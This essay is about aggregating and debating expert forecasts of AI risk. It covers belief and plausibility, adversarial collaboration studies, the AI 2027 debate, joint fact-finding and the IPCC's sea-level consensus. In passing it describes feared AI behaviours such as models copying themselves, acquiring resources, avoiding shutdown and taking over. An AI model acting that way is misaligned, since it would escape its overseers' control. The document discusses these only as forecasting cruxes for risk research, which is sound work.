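He uses the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At least two have no star, so the *plausibility* of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

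More exactly, a person has one unit of *mass* to divide among sets of possible outcomes. On the panel's question, she puts a share *Y* on arrival by 2040 and a share *N* on no arrival. She leaves the remaining share, *I*, on both outcomes together, because her evidence does not say how to split it. The three shares add up to 1, and

- belief in arrival is *Y*, the share that her evidence commits to it;
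- plausibility of arrival is *Y* + *I*, or 1 − *N*, the share that her evidence does not commit against it.

Without ignorance, belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability. Otherwise, Lohn calculates the probability as *Y*/(*Y* + *N*), which ignores *I*.

Farah and Georg are two of the experts who said 10%. Farah has studied strong evidence on each side and finds the case against AGI arriving by 2040 nine times as strong as the case for it. Georg arrives at the same ratio but has almost no evidence. A new study then concludes that AGI will arrive by 2040, and both think the study has a 50% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it is no evidence either way, so its shares are *Y* = 0.5, *N* = 0 and *I* = 0.5.

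*Dempster's rule* combines two independent sources by multiplying their shares, discarding the products of contradictory shares and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Farah starts with shares of 0.09 for arrival, 0.81 against and 0.10 for ignorance. The products add up to 0.14 for arrival, 0.405 against and 0.05 for ignorance. The other 0.405 comes from contradictory shares, so she discards it and divides the three remaining totals by their sum, 0.595. Georg does the same, starting with 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90.

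| | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah before the study | 9% | 19% | 10% |
| Georg before the study | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Farah after the study | 24% | 32% | 26% |
| Georg after the study | 48% | 95% | 91% |

An official who knew only that both had said 10% would not have expected them to react so differently. Georg's 91% is suspicious, though, because it rests almost entirely on a study that may be worthless. The problem comes from the formula for the probability, whose convention for handling ignorance produced most of his 10%. If they had each split their ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, Georg would have said 46% before the study and Farah would have said 14%.

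Lohn applies the method to a real panel in which one group gave a 25% chance of extinction by AI and the other 0.1%. Both groups could in principle have a belief of 0.05% and differ only over the evidence against extinction and how much they do not know. He thinks their beliefs probably differ too, given the arguments each side made, but the organisers asked only for probabilities.

He makes the modest proposal that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and, separately, how strong it is against. He admits that experts have had less practice with these questions and that their answers would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable. The answers are also harder to check. A Brier score will eventually penalise a bad forecast of 10%, but Georg can say that his range of 1% to 91% allowed for the outcome whether or not the event happens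 by 2040.

### Reporting the ten experts

The government could receive the panel's answers in any of these forms:

| Report | What it would say | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 40% | The split between the experts |
| Full distribution | Five experts at 10%, five at 70% | How much evidence each expert has |
| Belief and plausibility | 7% to 73% | Whether the range comes from ignorance or disagreement |

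The median also depends heavily on whom the organisers invite, as it did with the eight experts' dates. Replacing one expert who says 10% with one who says 70% would raise the median from 40% to 70%.

The full distribution at least prompts an official to ask why there are two groups. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a similar split over catastrophe, between experts who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, also prefers to show the whole distribution when estimates span several orders of magnitude, because "means are misleading". But Farah and Georg would appear at the same point on the chart. Readers may also infer from the even split that the two views are equally well supported, when it may only reflect who was invited to the panel.

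The range in the last row comes from treating each cluster as one source and assuming that no expert has any ignorance, as an analyst with only the ten probabilities might. The two clusters' shares for arrival multiply to 0.07 and their shares against it to 0.27, and the remaining 0.66 is contradictory. *Yager's rule* counts this contradiction as ignorance, which gives a belief of 7% and a plausibility of 73%. Ten experts who agreed completely but knew very little could produce the same range.

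Dempster's rule instead discards the contradiction and gives a single estimate of 21%. Applying it to all ten experts separately would give about 0.1%, far below anyone's estimate, because the rule treats each expert's view as independent evidence. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same material. When there is no ignorance, this means taking the geometric mean of their odds, which here gives 34%.

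The most useful report would probably list the ten probabilities with each expert's reasons and answers to Lohn's two extra questions. An official who needs a number for a cost estimate could then calculate it with both 10% and 70% and see whether the policy choice changes.

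## Adversarial collaboration and the search for cruxes

An official who receives five forecasts of 10% and five of 70% could ask the two groups to work out together why they differ. Psychologists have a procedure for this called adversarial collaboration, and since 2022 researchers have tried versions of it on disputes about AI. The participants learned a good deal about one another's views, but most did not change their own.

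### Debate as joint research

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together on a test or statement that both sides accept as fair. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted it as an alternative to the usual exchange of critical articles, in which nobody concedes anything. In his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, he described it as a good-faith attempt to conduct a debate by doing research together, with an agreed arbiter if necessary. He did not expect complete agreement, and thought the opponents' joint paper should set out their remaining disagreements.

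Kahneman later took part in an adversarial collaboration that largely settled its question. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' everyday happiness stops rising once income reaches about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their 2023 paper with Mellers, *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, found that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest 15% to 20% of people. Kahneman and Deaton's questions had mainly picked up differences in unhappiness, while Killingsworth had looked at averages, which hid the levelling off among the unhappy minority.

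Philip Tetlock, one of the leaders of the Good Judgment Project, has also championed adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study he co-wrote with Rosenberg, Karger and others, describes the usual rules. Each side shows that it can state the other's view fairly, and then both agree in advance what data would move them towards the other's position. This means looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute.

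The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had some of these features, since it paid people for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had "materially moved" the other. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's figure.

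Readers suggested some simple explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little. One participant noticed that the conversation tailed off, and another saw no one with much expertise in machine learning. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next study partly to test these objections.

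### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then through a wider search.

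Every participant forecast the probability that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The sceptics also read introductory material on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

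The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but little of this was due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. (GPT-4 had just come out.) One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant, who went from 65% to 55%, said the discussions had made it seem more likely that AI could take over without wiping people out.

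Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. The study had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating, so it cannot show exactly how much the arguments affected the forecasts.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first, proposed by the tournament's readers, was that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched quite well. Concerned participants knew, for instance, that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and would require too many separate things to go wrong. Sceptics knew that concerned participants regarded AI alignment, getting AI to behave as people intend, as difficult and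 unsolved.

The study calls this "moderate" evidence against the explanation in its summary but "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. People can also list an argument correctly without appreciating its strength. But the objection that these people hadn't heard the arguments looks much weaker than it did after the tournament.

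### Value of information

The next explanation was that the groups disagreed about what would happen in the near future. If so, events by 2030 should bring their views closer together. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. People spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these questions and about an hour on four.

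For each question, a participant gave the probability *c* that the crux would happen, and the probability *p*₁ of catastrophe if it did. The organisers already had the participant's overall probability of catastrophe, *p*, and could work out *p*₀, the probability if the crux did not happen, from the rule

*p* = *cp*₁ + (1 − *c*)*p*₀.

To be consistent, today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. One sceptic's estimates broke this rule during the project. The sceptic had put the risk at one in 100 million, then estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upwards. This meant the original figure was too low, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten.

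The rule also limits how much anyone with a very low forecast can expect to learn. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will later rise above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The *value of information* (VOI) of a question measures how much a person expects the answer to change her forecast. To compute it, one needs a measure of the distance between two probabilities. The study used

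*K*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

with logarithms to base 10. This is the improvement in score that someone should expect from switching from *p* to *q* if *q* is right, when the score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. The value of information is then

VOI = *c* × *K*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *K*(*p*₀, *p*).

The study uses logarithms on the grounds that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. A question has the largest possible value if its answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Dividing by that maximum makes it easier to compare people who start from very different forecasts.

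The study gives two illustrative people, each with a fairly good crux:

| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Largest possible value | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the largest possible value | 5.2% | 9.5% |

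For the concerned person, *K* is 0.0536 if the crux happens and 0.0025 if it does not, so the value is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127. The crux would cut her forecast to a quarter of its present level, but she thinks it is unlikely, and she would learn little if it did not happen.

The organisers identified the question whose answer would be most informative to each participant. The median participant in the concerned group would get 5.3% as much information from that answer as from knowing the outcome in advance, and the median sceptic would get 9.5%. At least half the participants in each group therefore had no question that would give them even a tenth of that information.

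### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. If their probabilities of catastrophe are *a* and *b*, the study measures their disagreement by

*D* = *K*(*a*, *b*) + *K*(*b*, *a*).

The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement later:

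VOD = *D* − [*w* × *D*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *D*₀].

*D*₁ is their disagreement if the crux happens, *D*₀ is their disagreement if it does not, and *w* combines their two forecasts of the crux using the geometric mean of the odds. A question with a positive value is a *convergent crux*, and one with a negative value is a *divergent crux*.

In the study's example of a nearly perfect crux, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will know whether the growth has happened, and they will agree almost completely about the risk.

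The example works only because Alice and Bob disagree about the crux. Suppose that they gave it the same probability *c*, and that Bob would remain the more worried of the two whatever happened. Using *b* for his probabilities and *a* for hers, the expected gap between them would be

*c*(*b*₁ − *a*₁) + (1 − *c*)(*b*₀ − *a*₀) = *b* − *a*,

which is the gap they have now. This follows from the rule that each person's forecast is the average of her possible later ones.

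The two people in the table show the same thing if we treat their cruxes as a single question. They are now 24 points apart. The gap would fall to 2.83 points if the crux happened and grow to 29.29 if it did not, so the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, which is still 24. If their views crossed, with the sceptic becoming the more worried one in some cases, the expected gap would be larger than 24 points. The expected gap on the study's logarithmic measure also cannot shrink when both people give the crux the same probability, and for this pair it would grow by about 30%.

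People who want to narrow a long-range disagreement therefore have to find a nearer-term question on which they already disagree. An event that both sides consider equally likely may still narrow their disagreement, but neither side can expect this in advance.

### The best crux, and the worst

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting the quick and longer versions of the question together.

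The study works through one typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR reaches this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise forecast of the crux is 22.17%. The study reports that the expected gap falls by 5.35%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. That percentage comes from the logarithmic measure, but the study seems to have applied it to the gap in points. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, so the expected gap narrows by about 1 point rather than 1.2.

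Even that point of narrowing depends on the compromise forecast, which neither of them believes. Under Yael's forecast of the crux, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Under Blake's, it falls to 20.9, because Blake thinks METR is less likely to find these abilities and that Yael will have to lower their estimate if it doesn't. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so any narrowing they expect has to come from the other person.

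If METR does report these abilities, both groups will worry more and the gap between them in percentage points will probably widen. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, where METR finds nothing and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried.

These are the median answers to a few of the questions, for comparison with starting forecasts of 25% and 0.10%:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
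|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are released | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% |

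The two groups disagreed most about how informative the question about alignment researchers was. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, it was the most informative for the concerned group, but the median sceptic would not change their view based on the answer. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group would take a change of mind among people like themselves as a sign that something important had happened.

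Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. For example, questions about faster American economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems had no value of information for the median person on either side. The organisers' wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Participants thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different aims would all seek power and resources, but two questions on that subject also scored zero.

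All these estimates are unstable. One question asked concerned participants how likely catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two events. Their median answer was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, so the same events went from raising their forecast to lowering it. Concerned participants also mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them then lowered their forecasts because of political attention to AI. If people cannot predict how their own views will change over two months, we should have little confidence in their predictions for 2030.

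Each group had eleven people, so chance also affects the rankings. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants, only a few questions kept their ranks. They also did not ask how people would respond if several cruxes happened together, so the small effect of each question does not prove that the two sides will be just as far apart after the next few years.

### Disagreement after 2030

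The study found more support for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term. The groups agreed almost exactly on one capability milestone. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen.

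The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Some important tasks might still need people after AI could do 95% of them, as happened with self-driving cars. Physical abilities might take much longer than mental ones. Companies or governments might also build powerful AI and then decide not to use it widely. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

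Some of the 405-year gap may come from how the question was worded. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would have "displaced" people who chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or who gradually merged with AI.

The groups also looked more alike when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms over a thousand years. The list included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being:

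| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30% because each figure is the median of separate answers.)

The last row is easy to overinterpret, because the two groups may have had quite different disasters in mind and nobody has a record of accurate forecasting over centuries. On the narrower question of whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, their medians were 12% and 0.02%. The table still suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. Many sceptics accepted that AI could eventually do great harm, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

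The last explanation was that the groups had different outlooks on matters well beyond AI. The sceptics usually started from the observation that the world changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as predicted. The concerned group more often reasoned from theory and from cases of a more intelligent species driving others to extinction. One concerned participant said the sceptics listed everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed everything that must go right for it to survive. This explanation fits the transcripts, but it is the least tested of the four because the study did not measure outlook separately.

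A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*, as Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### Looking for a near-term dispute and finding little

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor put forward a much less dramatic view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to put a technology to use.

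That July, at a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini joined an attempt to find strongly held disagreements about the near future. After two days, they were surprised to have found none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. He and authors from both camps revised it until everyone accepted it, so it represents a consensus rather than just an aggregate of their views.

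Much of it concerns *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. The main points of agreement on AI itself came with differences attached:

| Both sides accept | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists | Whether companies can develop strong AGI in the lab, or need slow feedback from the real world |
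| Strong AGI within the next ten years would not be a normal technology | Whether that is likely |
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much benchmark scores say about real work |
| In 2029, AI may still sometimes fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Whether developers will fix this within about ten years or need much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
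| Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other ways of controlling AI could be enough for strong AGI |

The authors also agreed that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and have independent auditors check them, and that governments should employ people who understand the technology. Both camps thought that the spread of useful AI products through the economy was generally good, and that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret.

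All of them thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, only just agreed, since their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

The arithmetic above helps explain the failure at the workshop. People who expect the same events in 2027 cannot expect those events to bring their views closer together. Their shared expectations also help explain why each side can watch new models come out without feeling contradicted.

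The agreement is looser than it looks, however. Someone who gives benchmark saturation by 2028 a 20% chance and someone who gives it 90% can both sign a statement that it is "possible". Apart from the *AI 2027* team's dates, the essay contains hardly any numbers to reveal such a difference. If the authors had voted privately on each statement and attached a probability, the essay would have been a better record of what they agreed on.

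Later results support the statement about benchmarks. The essay included ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, among the tests that AI might saturate. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 under the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed. The best score in March had been about 0.5%.

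Doubts about what benchmarks measure have also gained support. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a version of one of the programming benchmarks the essay names, and announced in February 2026 that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Some of its problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

The prediction that looks most likely to be wrong is that AI will still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unpublished model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Even if only some of the manuscripts are correct, that seems close to independent discovery in mathematics. The evidence is weaker in other fields. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026)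 gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

The essay also says that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". Anthropic has since declared that it met its own threshold of doubling the pace of progress. The essay doesn't say whether doubling the pace would count as dramatic, so each camp can claim to have been right. Nobody can judge the statements about 2029 yet.

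### Why there is no obvious middle position

Readers have often tried to find a position halfway between the two accounts. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think this is hard because each account is a worldview with its own mutually supporting assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence. Combining a few claims from each may produce an incoherent position. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

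The two sides also name different cruxes. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement as central and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly mentioned it. They replied that the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology, in the need for real-world data and slow-moving institutions, so a system that improves its own design will not remove them. When the *AI 2027* team asks them to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline because they think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already accept the other side's worldview.

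The camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Many people think the speed is unprecedented and point to how quickly ChatGPT gained users. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is different from use, and that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. They say each camp seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes in.

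Some of this is persuasive, but a middle position is easier to hold than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. An uncertain reader can give one story a 30% chance of being roughly right and the other 70%, and prepare for both without blending them. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so that one can consistently accept one set and reject the other. Someone could therefore agree with them that AI will spread slowly and with Kokotajlo that it will be hard to control.

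Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that self-improvement is not a crux for them also needs qualifying. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it is achieved. That would make it a "red flag" in the 2023 study's terms, an event that someone thinks unlikely but that would change their mind considerably. Its expected value may be low for Narayanan and Kapoor, but it is the kind of event they and their opponents should define carefully in advance. At the time of the joint essay, work was still under way on measurements that could help tell which future is coming.

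### Why the debaters stayed put

The happiness researchers had a large dataset that bore directly on their dispute. The participants in the 2023 study had no data on 2100, only arguments, most of which they had probably heard before. If two people start from different priors and have already taken each other's arguments into account, hearing them again should not move them much, so the lack of movement is weak evidence of stubbornness.

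Rosenberg and colleagues also raise less flattering possibilities, including social pressure and the tendency to reason towards conclusions one already likes. The importance that people gave to their own peers' opinions could reflect these influences or a sensible policy of trusting those whose reasoning has seemed sound. The study cannot distinguish between the two.

The selection of participants may explain the result as much as anything. The organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics still gave forecasts below 1% after months of debate in the tournament, so the pool probably no longer included anyone whom the usual arguments could easily persuade. Researchers who have chosen a career in AI safety are also unlikely to abandon their concern after 31 hours of discussion. Studying 22 such people can reveal a lot about how committed opponents think, but very little about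 how the same arguments would affect an undecided civil servant.

There is little evidence that audiences change their minds on this subject much more than disputants do, even though they have less to lose by it. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, about two-thirds of the audience agreed beforehand that AI research poses an existential threat, and the share fell by only a few percentage points after the speeches. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, but that looks more like a reaction to the news than to a debate, and they say that one product release has no bearing on their argument.

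A fairer test would recruit officials who have not taken a side, give a random half of them the best exchanges from the 2023 study, and ask everyone for forecasts before and after. This would show whether the arguments can persuade people who have no position to defend, and the other half would serve as the comparison group that the original study lacked.

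## Joint fact-finding and scientific assessment panels

The sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 study exchanged arguments for eight weeks, but nobody collected new evidence for them. Opponents in disputes over dams or factories sometimes commission research together. Governments more often ask a panel of scientists to review existing research and agree on a summary. AI now has several such panels, but nothing that fully counts as research commissioned jointly by opponents.

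### Commissioning research with an opponent

In *joint fact-finding*, the parties to a dispute together choose the questions, the experts and the methods of an inquiry. It replaces the usual arrangement, in which each side hires its own experts and gets the report it hoped for. Karl, Susskind and Wallace (2007), in *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe*, recommend it as a way of bringing science into policy. The steps below broadly follow the MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding*:

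1. A mediator convenes everyone with a stake in the outcome, especially those who could later reject the findings.
2. The parties agree on the questions. "Is the smelter harming the town?" is too vague to study, but "Do children downwind have more lead in their blood than children upwind?" is not.
3. They choose experts whom all of them trust.
4. They settle the methods before anyone knows the results, including how large a difference would count as a "yes".
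5. They receive the results together, question the experts and discuss what follows.

The fourth step matters for the same reason as resolution criteria in forecasting. A smelting company that has approved the blood tests in advance will find it awkward to call them worthless afterwards. It can still argue that the harm is small compared with the jobs it provides. The MIT group warns that people who share the same results may still disagree because they have different values or interpret the data differently.

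The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more combative procedure in 1967 to protect scientific advice from outside influence, and people debated it vigorously in the mid-1970s (Jurs, 2010, *Science Court*). In a *science court*, advocates for each side would present factual claims to a panel of judges, all scientists uninvolved in the dispute and established in neighbouring fields. Unchallenged claims would stand, and the judges would give their opinion on the rest without recommending a policy.

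Unlike joint fact-finding, a science court can reach a verdict when the opponents refuse to cooperate. But its advocates argue to win, and the losing side has no say in how the judges reach their opinion. The parties must also agree to appear. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court to settle a dispute between farmers and power companies over a high-voltage line, but it was never held.

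### Kidney disease in Nicaragua

A dispute at a Nicaraguan sugar company shows what joint fact-finding can achieve. In 2008 former cane workers and their families complained to CAO, the office that handles complaints about the World Bank Group's lending to private companies. Many of the workers had chronic kidney disease, and they suspected that pesticides and working conditions had caused it. The company, which had borrowed from the World Bank Group, denied responsibility.

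CAO's mediators start by helping the parties agree on ground rules, such as how to deal with the press and what to keep confidential. Here the two sides agreed to ask what was causing the disease and how to help people who already had it. They then jointly chose a team from Boston University to investigate the cause.

The team's initial review, in 2009, found no evidence that the company's practices caused the disease, but also too little good data to rule it out. The researchers then took samples at the plantation. Signs of kidney injury increased over the harvest among workers in some of the more strenuous field jobs, which fitted the theory that heat and dehydration partly caused the disease. The researchers also found signs of kidney damage in teenagers who had not yet worked in the cane fields, so something outside the job might contribute too.

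The cause therefore remained unresolved. The company and the workers still reached a shared decision, agreeing on food aid, better local medical care and other support without waiting for a consensus on the cause.

A later case on the Hawaiian island of Kauai ended in a similar way. Residents and seed companies disagreed about whether pesticides from the companies' fields were making people ill. The state and the county paid for a joint fact-finding group. In 2016 the group reported that it could not establish that the pesticides had caused harm, but that the available data were too poor to show they were safe. It recommended testing the island's air, soil and water. Each side could cite part of the findings in its favor, but both now had a list of the measurements that were missing.

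Such cases can't show how often the method works. Its advocates are optimistic, and the University of Utah College of Law's *Better together* reports that opinions often turn out to differ less than anyone expected, but this is a practitioner's impression, not a count. A 2019 conference paper, *Building shared understanding and advancing shared governance through multi-stakeholder joint fact finding*, describes the approach as under-used and studies it through cases. People who agree to investigate together are probably more willing to compromise than people who refuse, so even a high success rate would not prove much. Joint fact-finding seems to have no equivalent of the Delphi experiments, in which researchers assigned people to different procedures and checked their answers. The evidence that it beats an ordinary expert report is weak, although letting both sides approve the methods in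 advance is sensible enough without such evidence.

### The ice that the IPCC left out

A *scientific assessment panel* reviews published research and negotiates a text that its members can accept. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write its reports, and member governments approve the summary line by line. The result is a consensus in the strict sense, and the IPCC's 2007 report is an example of how one can go wrong.

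Scientists were trying to project how far the sea would rise by the end of the century. Their models could account reasonably well for expanding warm water and melting glaciers, but not for the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would slide into the sea faster. In 2001 the IPCC judged West Antarctica very unlikely to contribute much this century, but in 2002 an Antarctic ice shelf disintegrated and the glaciers behind it sped up. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) reproduces the abstract of a study by O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, who interviewed participants to find out how the earlier consensus broke down.

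The 2007 report gave a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea-level rise, which excluded any future rapid change in ice flow. It noted that faster flow might add another 10 to 20 cm and that even larger values were possible. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, quotes the report's statement that there was "no consensus" on the magnitude of these ice-flow processes.

| Source | Sea-level rise by about 2100 | Treatment of faster ice flow |
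|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2001 | 9–88 cm | Left out of the range because the authors thought it very unlikely |
| IPCC, 2007 | 18–59 cm | Left out of the range because the authors could not agree on its size |
| Pfeffer and colleagues, 2008 | 80–200 cm | Estimated from how fast glaciers could physically move |
| IPCC, 2021, very high emissions | 63–101 cm as the likely range | Authors added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out |

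(The rows use different emissions scenarios and baseline years, so small differences between them mean little.)

Anyone reading only the headline figures in 2007 would have concluded that the worst case for sea-level rise had improved by 29 cm, just as many specialists were becoming more worried about the ice. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to the expected outcome, and that its numbers then became anchored in policymakers' minds. In their view, the basic science of climate change was no longer in doubt, so governments needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) made a more personal complaint about scientists' caution, writing that "we may rue reticence, if it serves to lock in future disasters."

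*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply by leading IPCC report authors, said that the critics had made misleading statements. It denied that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk. The IPCC report supports part of this defence, since it named the missing process, warned that the sea might rise further and gave no upper limit. Inventing a number for a process nobody could model would also have been hard to justify.

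Both sides have a point. The text was accurate, but people copy the numbers in a table far more often than the qualification above it. An engineer designing a sea wall needs a figure for the bad case, and 59 cm was the only one that looked official.

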